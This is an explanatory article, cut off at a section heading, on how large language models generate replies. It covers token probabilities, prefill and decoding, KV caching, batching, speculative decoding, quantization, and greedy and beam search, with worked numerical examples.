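# Prefill and decoding in large language models: how replies are generated, and how the choice of search or sampling method changes quality and safety

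## From a prompt to a reply: the basic steps

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every unit of text that could come next. A separate procedure picks one unit, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes this left-to-right scheme, called autoregressive generation, as the most common one today.

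The decoding procedure can pick tokens by different rules, and the same model can solve a problem under one rule and fail it under another. It can also answer a request in one run and decline it in the next. To see why, it helps to know what the model computes and which steps happen outside it.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. English words are often one token each, because English makes up so much of the training data. Words in other languages tend to break into more pieces. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy becomes 27 tokens. Tokenisers also change between versions of a product. According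 to the AI company Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, splits the same text into more tokens than its predecessor did. A given token limit therefore covers less text than before, and the same price per token makes a given text more expensive to process.

The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems vary between runs, describes the calculation. The network's last layer produces a vector (a list of numbers), h, for the final position in the text. Each vocabulary token i has its own vector, wᵢ, and constant, bᵢ, both fixed by training. The logit is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Because h changes with the text, a token can score high in one context and low in another.

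Logits can be negative, and they don't add up to one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens and, when asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model gave them the logits 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
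|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 |
| Darwin | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 |
| The | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 |
| Alfred | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 |

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.718 times as probable, whether the logits are 2 and 1 or 12 and 11.

A reply is a sequence of such tokens, and its probability is a product. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of a reply y:

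p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the autoregressive factorisation, an exact application of the chain rule of probability. Each factor is one next-token distribution, conditional on the prompt and all earlier reply tokens. In the example, suppose the model gives "Darwin" a probability of 0.95 after "Charles", and gives 0.9 to ending the reply there. The reply "Charles Darwin" has probability 0.644 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.55. If ending after a bare "Darwin" also has probability 0.9, that reply has probability of about 0.21. Both replies are correct, so the probability the model assigns to a single fact is spread over several wordings.

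There are too many possible replies to list and compare. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different continuations of 20 tokens. The decoding method is the rule that builds a reply from the next-token distributions without examining every possible reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, starting here with "Charles". Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. A random number between 0 and 1 selects "Charles" if it falls below 0.644, "Darwin" if it falls between 0.644 and 0.881, and so on, so a draw of 0.7 starts the reply with "Darwin". Other methods reshape the distribution before the draw or keep several partial replies going at once.

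### One request, step by step

A user types the question about *The Origin of Species* into a chat window. The application first assembles the text the model will receive. It places the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions on role and tone, before the user's words and adds markers to show whose turn is whose. Users normally see none of this. The system prompt of one model, Claude Opus 4, is 1,700 words long, as Jurafsky and Martin note, so a question of eight or nine words can be a very small part of x. The tokeniser then converts the whole text into token numbers.

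The next phase is prefill, in which the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. It can do this because the tokens are all known in advance. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the model must process the prompt's tokens, even though it doesn't have to choose them, because later tokens will need intermediate results, called keys and values, from each one. The output at the prompt's last position gives the first next-token distribution, from which the decoding method picks the first token of the reply. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) lists two purposes of prefill: storing the keys and values, and generating the first output token.

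Say the pick is "Charles". The decode phase now begins, and the model generates the rest of the reply one token at a time. "Charles" goes in as new input, a new distribution comes out, and the decoding method picks "Darwin". These steps must run in sequence because the model needs the second token to compute the distribution for the third. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) defines the phase as lasting until the model generates a special end-of-sequence token. This token is in the vocabulary and has a logit like any other, so the decoding method also affects the reply's length. An unlucky draw can end an answer early or let it run on.

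A reply also ends when it reaches the length limit, a maximum number of new tokens that the developer or the software sets. The limit cuts the text off even if the reply is unfinished. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how this affects accuracy. He ran Qwen3-8B, a small model with publicly available weights, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, using greedy decoding and changing only the limit. At 8 tokens the model got 0.08 percent of the problems right, and every reply hit the limit. At 256 tokens it got 51.55 percent, with 59.2 percent of replies cut off; at 512, 92.04 percent; and at 1,024, 93.18 percent, with almost no reply cut off. A low score can therefore come from the limit even when the model is able to solve the problems. Raising the limit helps little once replies have room to finish, so 512 tokens was nearly enough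 for this model on this task, though a task with longer solutions would need more.

### Keys, values and the KV cache

The keys and values are part of attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into the model's representation of the current one. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. The query works like a search term that is matched against keys, and the value is the information that a match passes on. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, including its own, turns the similarity scores into weights with a softmax, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values.

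Hydari and Iqbal work through a small example with the context "refund order please". At the position of "please", the weights are about 31 percent for "refund", 44 percent for "order" and 25 percent for "please" itself, so the result draws most on "order". A real model repeats this calculation many times. Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with 128 of these attention units.

In a left-to-right model, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so its keys and values stay the same no matter what text follows. Recomputing them for every new token would be wasteful. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, give this as the reason for the KV cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Queries don't need storing because the model uses each one only at its own position. For example, with a 1,000-token prompt and a 100-token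 reply, 1,099 tokens precede the last reply token. To compute the distribution for that last token, a model without the cache would have to process all 1,099. With the cache, it processes only the newest of them and looks up the keys and values of the rest, but the cache takes up more memory as the text grows.

### Thinking tokens

Many current models go through an extra stage of training that rewards them for reaching correct answers on problems with several steps. Such a model generates reasoning before its visible answer, but the generation process is the same. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a reasoning trace, visible or hidden, is still a sequence of tokens, and that differences between two traces may come only from sampling over a longer chain. Some products add a real search outside the model, for instance by generating several attempts and choosing among them.

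In the notation above, the reply splits into thinking r and answer a, and p(r, a | x) = p(r | x) × p(a | x, r). Because the answer depends on the thinking before it, a different token early in the thinking can change the answer. When two runs of the same prompt give different answers, the user may be unable to see where they diverged. On Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, thinking is on by default, and Anthropic leaves the thinking text out of the response unless the developer asks for a summary.

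Thinking also uses up the length limit. When Verma switched thinking on for Qwen3-8B and capped replies at 256 tokens, the reasoning used the whole allowance on average, leaving a mean answer length of zero, and accuracy was 8.4 percent. The scoring program presumably found the correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning. This result is almost no evidence about whether thinking helps with mathematics, because the model never got to answer.

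### Prefill and response prefill

Developers also use the word "prefill" in a different sense. A response prefill is text that a developer places at the start of the model's reply, which the model then continues. In an example from Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide written for earlier models, the user asks about Claude's favourite colour and the developer supplies an opening that ends "it would be green because". A more practical prefill is a single opening brace, which makes the model skip the pleasantries and start directly with structured data in JSON format.

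The factorisation shows why the technique is so effective. The developer fixes the reply tokens y₁ to yₖ, and the decoding method starts picking at yₖ₊₁. Every later distribution is conditional on the fixed tokens, exactly as if the model had generated them, and nothing in the calculation marks them as somebody else's. An instruction in the prompt asks for a certain kind of opening, and the model may not comply. With a response prefill the opening is already there. (The two meanings do touch at one point: since these tokens are known in advance, the software can process them during prefill, together with the prompt.)

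Some services no longer let users supply the start of a reply. Claude Opus 4.6 was the model with which Anthropic dropped support, and it returns an error if a request includes one. Anthropic suggests using structured outputs or system prompt instructions instead. Claude Haiku 5.5 can also return an error. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines build the token sequence themselves, so they can start the reply with whatever they like.

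### Three things that can change a reply

Two runs can start from exactly the same tokens, including the hidden system prompt, and still produce different replies. The difference can come from the weights, the decoding method or the serving software.

The weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, determine the probability distribution the model computes from a given text. A provider who updates them has in effect swapped the model, even if the product keeps its name. The decoding method uses the distribution to choose tokens. With sampling, two runs can diverge at a step where the model computed identical probabilities. This randomness can in principle be controlled, because the random numbers come from a deterministic program. Hydari and Iqbal show that the same starting number, or seed, reproduces the same reply if everything else matches. Hosted services don't always give users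 that control. On Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, a request that sets the usual sampling parameters can return an error.

Serving software, also called an inference engine, runs the model's calculations on the hardware. The choice of engine can change the text, although ideally it would not and the effect is often very small. Computers round numbers, and different engines do their sums in different ways, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny discrepancy can change which one ranks first. From then on, the two replies continue from different contexts. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five engines with a reference library, Hugging Face's transformers. They kept the weights, prompts and hardware the same, used greedy decoding and sent one request at a time. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 78.47 percent of the GSM8K problems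 with the reference library and 61.87 percent with the engine Ollama, a gap of 16.6 percentage points. For the larger Qwen3 30B, the whole spread on the same problems was 0.09 points, so the big gap is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

Pape and colleagues attribute the differences partly to numerical drift and partly to defaults that users can correct, such as how an engine processes logits before choosing a token. An engine that silently adjusts the logits is using a different decoding method from the one the user asked for, even if the temperature (the setting that controls how random the draw is) is zero in both cases.

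## The cost of prefill and decoding, and ways to reduce it

Inference engines compete on how fast they run the model and how many users they can serve on one machine. Doing both well is difficult because the two phases of a request put very different loads on the hardware. Arithmetic usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, usually limits decoding.

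Users experience the phases as two kinds of waiting. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and getting the first token of the reply, including any time the request spends in a queue. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DistServe*, combine them into the total:

total time = time to first token + time per output token × tokens generated in the decode phase

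Whether the wait for the first token or the speed of later tokens matters more depends on the application. A chatbot should start quickly, but users gain little if it writes faster than they can read (Zhong and colleagues assume 250 words a minute). A tool that summarises documents can start later as long as it then writes quickly. A reply can also pause in the middle even when its average speed is good, so engineers often check the longest gaps between tokens too.

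### Arithmetic intensity

A chip must fetch a weight from memory before computing with it. It fetches some weights while computing with others, so an operation takes about as long as the slower of the two activities. Arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations the chip performs per byte it fetches, determines which is slower.

In 16-bit precision, each weight takes up two bytes, and the model does about two calculations with it per token, a multiplication and an addition. A decode step for a single request processes one token, so its intensity is about one calculation per byte. Prefill uses each fetched weight for every token in the prompt, so a 1,000-token prompt raises the intensity to about 1,000 calculations per byte.

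NVIDIA's datasheet for the H100, a common data-centre GPU, lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion calculations per second. That speed assumes that half the weights are zeros in a special pattern, so the peak for an ordinary model is half as high, about 989 trillion. At these peak rates, the chip can do about 295 calculations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Prefill of a long prompt needs far more calculations per byte than this, so it is limited by arithmetic speed. Decoding for one request is limited by memory bandwidth instead, and uses only about a three-hundredth of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

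Other estimates are roughly similar. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts single-token decoding at one to two calculations per byte, and *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per calculation in decoding as in prefill. However, *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialised chips, shows that memory bandwidth starts to matter for prefill when a prompt is very short, at around 64 tokens, or very long. Decoding many requests at once also brings decoding closer to being limited by arithmetic speed.

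### A worked example

Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 8.03 billion parameters, which take up 16.06 GB at 16-bit precision. Suppose it runs on one H100 GPU and receives a prompt of 8,192 tokens.

Prefill needs about 2 × 8.03 billion × 8,192 calculations, or 1.32 × 10¹⁴. At 989 trillion per second that takes at least 0.13 seconds. (The estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens in attention, but it also counts vocabulary parameters that most prompt positions don't use. At this length the two errors roughly cancel.)

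Prefill also fills the KV cache, whose size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 at the front stands for one key and one value. For this model, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 1.07 GB for the whole prompt. Each layer's 32 query heads share eight key-value heads. Without this sharing, the cache would be four times as large. Older models needed more memory per token, such as OPT-13B, from 2022, which needs about 800 KB according to Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*.

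Every decode step then reads all the weights again. Reading 16.06 GB at 3,350 GB per second takes 4.8 milliseconds, and reading the cache raises this to 5.1. A token in the reply therefore takes at least 300 times as long as a token in the prompt. A 500-token reply takes about 2.5 seconds, while a prompt 16 times as long takes 0.13 seconds.

These are lower bounds, and ordinary software can be much slower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 with one request at a time, using the standard PyTorch library. With 8,192 tokens of context, each step took about 18 milliseconds, and the bound was only 28 percent of that. Chen attributes the gap to the time the processor spends launching hundreds of small operations on the GPU. In a test on the similar Qwen 2.5 7B, recording the operations once and replaying them cut the step from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds.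 This supports the explanation but leaves part of the gap unexplained, since 11.8 milliseconds is still more than twice the bound. The gap matters to anyone buying hardware to serve one user at a time, because the H100 has 11 times the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's cheaper L4 but was only about 4.3 times as fast before that fix.

### Batching

Each decode step has to fetch 16 GB of weights even for a single request, so the engine can use the same fetch to serve several requests at once, which is called batching. The table extends the worked example to more requests, each with 8,192 tokens of context.

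| Requests in batch | Data read per step | Minimum step time | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 GB | 5.1 ms | 196 |
| 8 | 24.7 GB | 7.4 ms | 1,087 |
| 32 | 50.4 GB | 15.1 ms | 2,126 |

Processing 32 requests together instead of one produces about 11 times as many tokens per second, but each user receives tokens a third as fast. The gain is less than 32 times because the requests share the weights but not their KV caches. Throughput is much higher with short contexts. With 1,000 tokens each, 32 requests need only 6 milliseconds per step and produce about 5,300 tokens per second.

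Memory capacity is another limit. The weights leave about 64 GB of the H100's 80 GB free, enough for at most 59 of the 8,192-token requests even if nothing else needs space.

Prefill gains little from batching, since a single prompt can already keep the chip busy. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Throughput-Latency Tradeoff in LLM Inference with Sarathi-Serve*, tested both phases on Mistral 7B with 1,024-token prompts. Decoding throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of requests in the batch, while prefill throughput was already close to its maximum with one request.

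The simplest way to batch is to start a group of requests together and wait until all of them finish. This wastes capacity because replies differ in length. If one request needs 10 tokens and another needs 500, the first one's place stays empty for 490 steps while new users wait. A system called Orca introduced continuous batching, which updates the batch after every step, so that waiting requests can replace finished ones immediately. However, prefilling the prompts of new requests can delay replies that are already under way.

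### Paged memory

Continuous batching works better when more requests fit in memory, but early engines wasted much of it. They stored each request's KV cache in one contiguous block, and since a reply's length isn't known in advance, they reserved space for the longest reply allowed. Kwon and colleagues found that only 20.4 to 38.2 percent of the cache memory in these systems held actual keys and values.

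PagedAttention borrows from the way operating systems manage memory. It divides the cache into small blocks, of 16 tokens each by default, and assigns a new block only when the last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records their order. Each request therefore wastes at most 15 token positions, or about 2 MB for Llama 3.1 8B.

Looking up scattered blocks made the attention calculation 20 to 26 percent slower. Even so, on conversations from ChatGPT users, Kwon and colleagues found that their engine, vLLM, could sustain 1.7 to 2.7 times the request rate of a version of Orca that was given every reply's length in advance, at similar latency. They wrote that version themselves because Orca's code wasn't public. The advantage shrank when they ran a 175-billion-parameter model on short requests, because that setup had plenty of spare memory for the cache and arithmetic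 became the limit.

### Prefix caching

Many requests to the same application begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. Since later text doesn't affect a token's keys and values, two requests that start with the same tokens have the same cache entries up to the first difference. Prefix caching stores these entries once and skips that part of the prefill for later requests.

Engines find the shared part in different ways. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026) compares vLLM with SGLang, another open-source engine. vLLM computes an identifying number, or hash, for each 16-token block together with everything before it, and reuses blocks whose hashes match. SGLang keeps the stored sequences in a tree and compares tokens one by one. If two prompts share their first 1,000 tokens, vLLM can reuse 62 full blocks (992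 tokens), while SGLang can reuse all 1,000.

The savings can be large because agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many calls, send the same instructions repeatedly. Anwar and Keshvadi cite measurements in which 85 to 97 percent of prompt tokens in such workloads also occurred in another request. They calculate that an L4 running Llama 3.1 8B has room for at most 15 separate requests of 4,096 tokens, or 139 if the requests share 90 percent of their tokens.

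Developers get more from prefix caching if they put details that change between requests, such as a date or user name, at the end of the system prompt, because the engine has to recompute everything after the first difference. Stored prefixes also take up memory that active requests could use, so engines have to delete old ones. Prefix caching does little to speed up a long reply, because it shortens only prefill. In the worked example, reusing 90 percent of the prompt would cut prefill from 0.13 seconds to under 0.02, but the 500-token reply would still take 2.5 seconds to decode.

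### Chunked prefill

If the engine processes a long new prompt in one step, every reply in progress in the batch has to wait, and the other users can see their text freeze. Agrawal and colleagues call this a generation stall, and recorded stalls of several seconds in the version of vLLM current at the time.

Chunked prefill spreads the prompt over several steps. The engine sets a budget of tokens per step, generates the next token of each reply in progress, and fills the rest of the budget with a piece of the waiting prompt. With a budget of 2,048 and 32 replies in progress, each step has room for 2,016 prompt tokens, so the 8,192-token prompt takes five steps. On the H100, a full step would take at least 33 milliseconds. The other users would see a few slightly longer gaps between tokens instead of one pause of 130 milliseconds or more.

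Splitting prefill into chunks delays the new request's first token, because smaller chunks use the chip less efficiently and each chunk has to read the keys and values of all the chunks before it. Zhong and colleagues correctly object that with N chunks these reads grow in proportion to N², but the measured slowdown is moderate. For a 34-billion-parameter model, Agrawal and colleagues found that chunks of 512 tokens lengthened prefill by at most about 25 percent, and chunks of 2,048 tokens had almost no effect. In a test on summarising scientific papers, with chunks of up to 1,024 tokens, the 99th-percentile gap between tokens fell from 1.38 to 0.17 seconds, while the median time to first token rose from 3.78 to 3.90 seconds.

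Different default settings for chunked prefill, which splits long prompts, can distort comparisons between engines. Anwar and Keshvadi sent vLLM and SGLang prompts of 8,192 tokens that shared 90 percent of their text. With the default settings, vLLM's median time to first token was 64 times SGLang's. SGLang has a finer-grained prefix cache, but on this hardware it also split long prompts by default, and vLLM didn't. Turning on chunked prefill in vLLM removed 78 percent of the difference in capacity at the load where that difference was largest, and 30 to 67 percent of the difference in latency, depending on the conditions. Both engines were older releases, and newer versions of vLLM use chunked prefill by default wherever they can, so the factor of 64 is a poor guide to choosing an engine today.

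Even with matching settings, the engines' median time to first token at that load differed by a factor of 12, although their throughput differed by under 5 percent. The difference was so large because, when requests arrive slightly faster than an engine can finish them, the queue grows for as long as the test runs, and the measured delay depends on when the tester stops. A time to first token is hard to interpret without the request rate and the throughput.

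### Separate machines for the two phases

Chunking reduces the interference between prefill and decoding but doesn't eliminate it. Disaggregation goes further by running prefill on one group of GPUs and decoding on another. The first group processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to the second, which generates the reply. Operators can then choose the number and type of chips for each phase separately.

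Zhong and colleagues motivate their system, DistServe, with measurements of a 13-billion-parameter model on A100 GPUs. Within their latency limits, one GPU doing both prefill and decoding could handle about 1.6 requests per second, while a GPU doing only prefill could handle 5.6 and one doing only decoding could handle 10. Two prefill GPUs and one decoding GPU could in principle serve 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU, about twice as many as before. In full tests, DistServe served up to 7.4 times as many requests as existing systems, or met latency limits up to 12.6 times as strict, with more than 90 percent of requests inside the limits. According to *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026), a similar system, Splitwise, reached 1.4 times the throughput at 20 percent lower cost in one design and 2.35 times the throughput at equal cost and power in another.

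One drawback is that the prefill GPUs must send the cache to the decoding GPUs. Sending the 1.07 GB from the worked example would take about 0.34 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the network speed between machines in Zhong and colleagues' cluster. That is more than twice the minimum time for the prefill itself. Between GPUs inside one machine, at 600 GB per second, it would take less than 2 milliseconds, so DistServe keeps the transfers inside a machine when the network is slow. Each group of GPUs also needs its own copy of the weights.

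Later results are mixed. *Tropical* (2026) reports that disaggregation makes output steadier but lengthens queues before prefill, because fewer GPUs are available for it. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) tested one prefill worker with one decoding worker and found that the split made serving reasoning models worse, probably because these models generate long chains of thinking tokens, which leaves the prefill GPU with little work. According to *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane*, vLLM's own documentation warns that disaggregation doesn't in itself raise throughput.

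Even so, *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) reports that all major serving frameworks support the split and that DeepSeek and Google's Gemini use it at scale. The verdicts probably differ because an operator with hundreds of GPUs can size the two groups to fit its traffic, while one with two GPUs can't. For a small deployment, chunked prefill is the safer default.

### Speculative decoding

The techniques so far generate one token for each reply per pass through the model, but speculative decoding can generate several. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) describes a way to use the arithmetic capacity that sits idle during decoding. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens. The large target model then processes all the guesses in parallel, as it would process a prompt, and computes its own distribution at each position.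 Most of the time in a pass is spent reading weights, so checking four guesses takes little longer than generating one token.

The draft model's guesses follow its own probabilities, and simply keeping them would change the output. The acceptance rule corrects for this. Let p(x) be the target model's probability for token x, and q(x) the draft model's, both after any change that the decoding method makes to the distribution. If the draft model proposes x, the software accepts it with probability

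min(1, p(x) / q(x))

If it rejects x, it draws a replacement from the normalised positive part of p − q:

p′(x) = max(0, p(x) − q(x)) / Σᵧ max(0, p(y) − q(y))

The first rule makes tokens that the draft model proposes too often less likely, and the second gives the probability they lose to tokens it proposes too rarely. In the example shown here, p contains the next-token probabilities from the question about *The Origin of Species*, and q contains hypothetical probabilities from a draft model.

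| Next token | Target p | Draft q | Drafted and accepted | Drawn as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 0.644 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.644 |
| Darwin | 0.237 | 0.400 | 0.237 | 0 | 0.237 |
| The | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Alfred | 0.032 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |

The draft model proposes "Darwin" 40 percent of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.237 / 0.4, so "Darwin" is the output 23.7 percent of the time. Overall, the software accepts 81.9 percent of guesses. In the other 18.1 percent of cases, it draws "Charles" or "The" instead, and the total frequency of each word matches the target exactly.

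The same argument works for any p and q. The chance of drafting x and accepting it is

q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Write β for the sum of this over all tokens, which is the overall chance of acceptance. A rejection then has probability 1 − β. The sum in the denominator of p′ is also 1 − β, because max(0, p − q) equals p − min(p, q), and p adds up to one. The two cancel, so the chance of rejecting a guess and then drawing x is p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Adding the two routes gives

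min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x)

The quality of the draft model therefore affects the speed of decoding but not the distribution of the output.

After a rejection, the software discards all later guesses, because the draft model based them on the rejected token. If it accepts every guess, it draws one more token from the target distribution, which the same pass has already computed. Each token therefore follows the target distribution given the tokens before it. The whole reply does too, because its probability is the product of these conditional probabilities.

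Suppose the software accepts each guess with probability α, independently of the others, and the draft model proposes γ tokens. Every pass yields at least one token. It yields a second if the first guess passes, a third if the first two pass, and so on. The expected number is

1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, the expected output is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096, or about 3.36 tokens per pass. If a draft step takes 5 percent as long as a target step, the four draft steps add 20 percent to the time, and the speed-up is 3.36 / 1.2 = 2.8. But the target model processes five positions to produce those 3.36 tokens, so it does about 1.5 times the usual arithmetic.

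Measured gains are in this range. On an 11-billion-parameter translation model handling one request at a time, Leviathan and colleagues got a speed-up of 2.6 with ordinary sampling and 3.4 with greedy decoding. The decoding method changes p and q, the two models' token probabilities, and in these tests the models agreed more often under greedy decoding. A more accurate draft model can give a smaller speed-up if it is slower. In the greedy translation test, a draft model with 800 million parameters had 82 percent of its guesses accepted, against 75 percent for one with 77 million, but its slowness cut the speed-up from 3.4 to 1.7. Other ways of drafting can give larger gains. *Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference* (2024) reports a speed-up on Vicuna-33B of 1.79 with an ordinary draft model and 2.81 with EAGLE, which drafts from the target model's own internal vectors.

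Speculative decoding depends on idle arithmetic capacity. A busy server running large batches has less of it, and rejected guesses take time away from other users. The method is most attractive when there are few requests and each user wants a fast reply.

### Quantization, and which techniques are exact

Quantization also speeds up decoding by storing the weights in fewer bits, rounding each one to the nearest value on a coarser scale. With 4 bits per weight instead of 16, Llama 3.1 8B shrinks from 16 GB to about 4 GB, and the minimum time to read the weights on an H100 falls from 4.8 to 1.2 milliseconds. The 12 GB saved could hold the KV caches of 11 more requests with 8,192 tokens each. Engines can quantize the KV cache too.

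The software has to use the smaller weights efficiently. Chen ran Qwen 2.5 7B on an L4 GPU with three implementations of roughly 4-bit weights. A decode step took 62.3 milliseconds with 16-bit weights. One implementation reduced this only to 59.4, another to 45.2, and the third, whose code suits this type of chip, to 17.4.

Quantization differs from most of the other techniques in what it does to the reply. Batching, paged memory, prefix caching, chunked prefill and disaggregation change when and where the hardware does a calculation, or save it from doing the same one twice. In ideal arithmetic, with no rounding, they would leave every logit as it was. Speculative decoding is exact in a slightly weaker sense. With greedy decoding it produces the same tokens as the target model alone. With sampling it preserves the probability of every reply, but it uses random numbers differently, so the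 same seed can give a different text. (On real hardware, rounding can still change a reply, as it can between engines.)

Quantization replaces the weights with approximations, so the logits change even if the arithmetic is exact. The effect on a given task may be too small to notice, but only testing on that task can show whether it is. If the target model is quantized, speculative decoding preserves the quantized model's distribution, so it doesn't restore the original one.

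Some forms of speculative decoding are approximate too. Leviathan and colleagues describe a lenient version that accepts more guesses than the exact rule allows, and *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites newer methods that also relax the check. Accepting more guesses makes these methods faster, but it also shifts the replies towards the draft model's probabilities. A deployer who sees "speculative decoding" in an engine's settings should check which rule it uses before assuming that the replies still follow the large model's probabilities.

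## Searching for the most probable reply: greedy decoding and beam search

A decoding method can aim to find the reply with the highest overall probability, which statisticians call the mode. There are too many possible replies to compare them all, so greedy decoding and beam search build a probable reply step by step. Neither uses random numbers, so the same prompt always gives the same reply if arithmetic is exact.

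Both methods work well for some tasks. But between 2017 and 2020 researchers found that searching more thoroughly for the most probable text often made the text worse, and in extreme cases produced no text at all. There are several competing explanations, with different implications for current models.

### Greedy decoding

Because greedy decoding keeps only one sequence and never revises a choice, it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose every reply has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.5, B with 0.4 or C with 0.1. The most probable continuation of A has probability 0.4, and that of B has 0.9. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a reply with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The most probable reply starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding discards B before the model has computed what could follow it. This can happen when a common opening has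 many plausible continuations and a rarer opening has only one.

### Beam search

Beam search keeps k partial replies instead of one, where k is the beam width. It ranks them by log-probability:

s(y) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Adding logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying probabilities, and it avoids products too small for a computer to store accurately. Since a probability is at most 1, its logarithm is at most 0, so a new token can never raise the score.

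Implementations differ in their details. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, give a simple version:

1. Start with an empty reply, whose score is 0.
2. Run the model on every unfinished sequence in the beam, and form a candidate from each possible next token by adding its log-probability to the score.
3. Add any finished sequences to the candidates, with their scores unchanged.
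4. Keep the k candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. If the best one ends with the end-of-sequence token, return it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In the example, a beam of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first token. After the second, it compares the continuations of both:

| Sequence | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| B and its best continuation | 0.36 | −1.022 |
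| A and its best continuation | 0.20 | −1.609 |

Beam search returns the reply starting with B. Discarding C did no harm here, because C starts with a probability of 0.1 and adding tokens can't raise it. In longer texts, beam search may discard the most probable reply early on. With a width of 1, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a shortcut for step 2 that avoids sorting every possible continuation. Each sequence needs to contribute only its k best continuations, since no more than k of them can be kept. With a width of 4 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the software ranks 16 candidates instead of 512,000.

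### Finished sequences and length

Stopping when the best sequence is finished is safe as long as the software uses plain log-probabilities, because the unfinished sequences can't gain on it. However, plain log-probabilities favour short replies, since every extra token lowers the score. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, list three common corrections for a sequence of m tokens:

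- Length normalisation: s(y) / m
- The correction in Google's 2016 translation system: s(y) / [(5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α]
- Word reward: s(y) + γm

Length normalisation ranks sequences by their average log-probability per token. In Google's formula, α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 turns it off. The word reward adds a fixed bonus γ for each token. The table compares a 4-token candidate with a total log-probability of −4 and an 8-token candidate with −6.

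| Scoring rule | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-probability | −4.00 | −6.00 | Short |
| Length normalisation | −1.00 | −0.75 | Long |
| Google's correction, α = 1 | −2.67 | −2.77 | Short |
| Word reward, γ = 0.6 | −1.60 | −1.20 | Long |

The same model with the same beam can thus return different replies depending on a scoring rule that many users never look at.

These corrections also complicate stopping, because a longer sequence can now outscore a finished one. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, derived a rule that stops the search only when no later candidate can score higher. In Chinese–English translation, adding this rule to length normalisation raised BLEU scores by about 0.9 points. BLEU measures, on a 100-point scale, how closely a translation's word sequences match those of human translations.

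### What a wider beam costs

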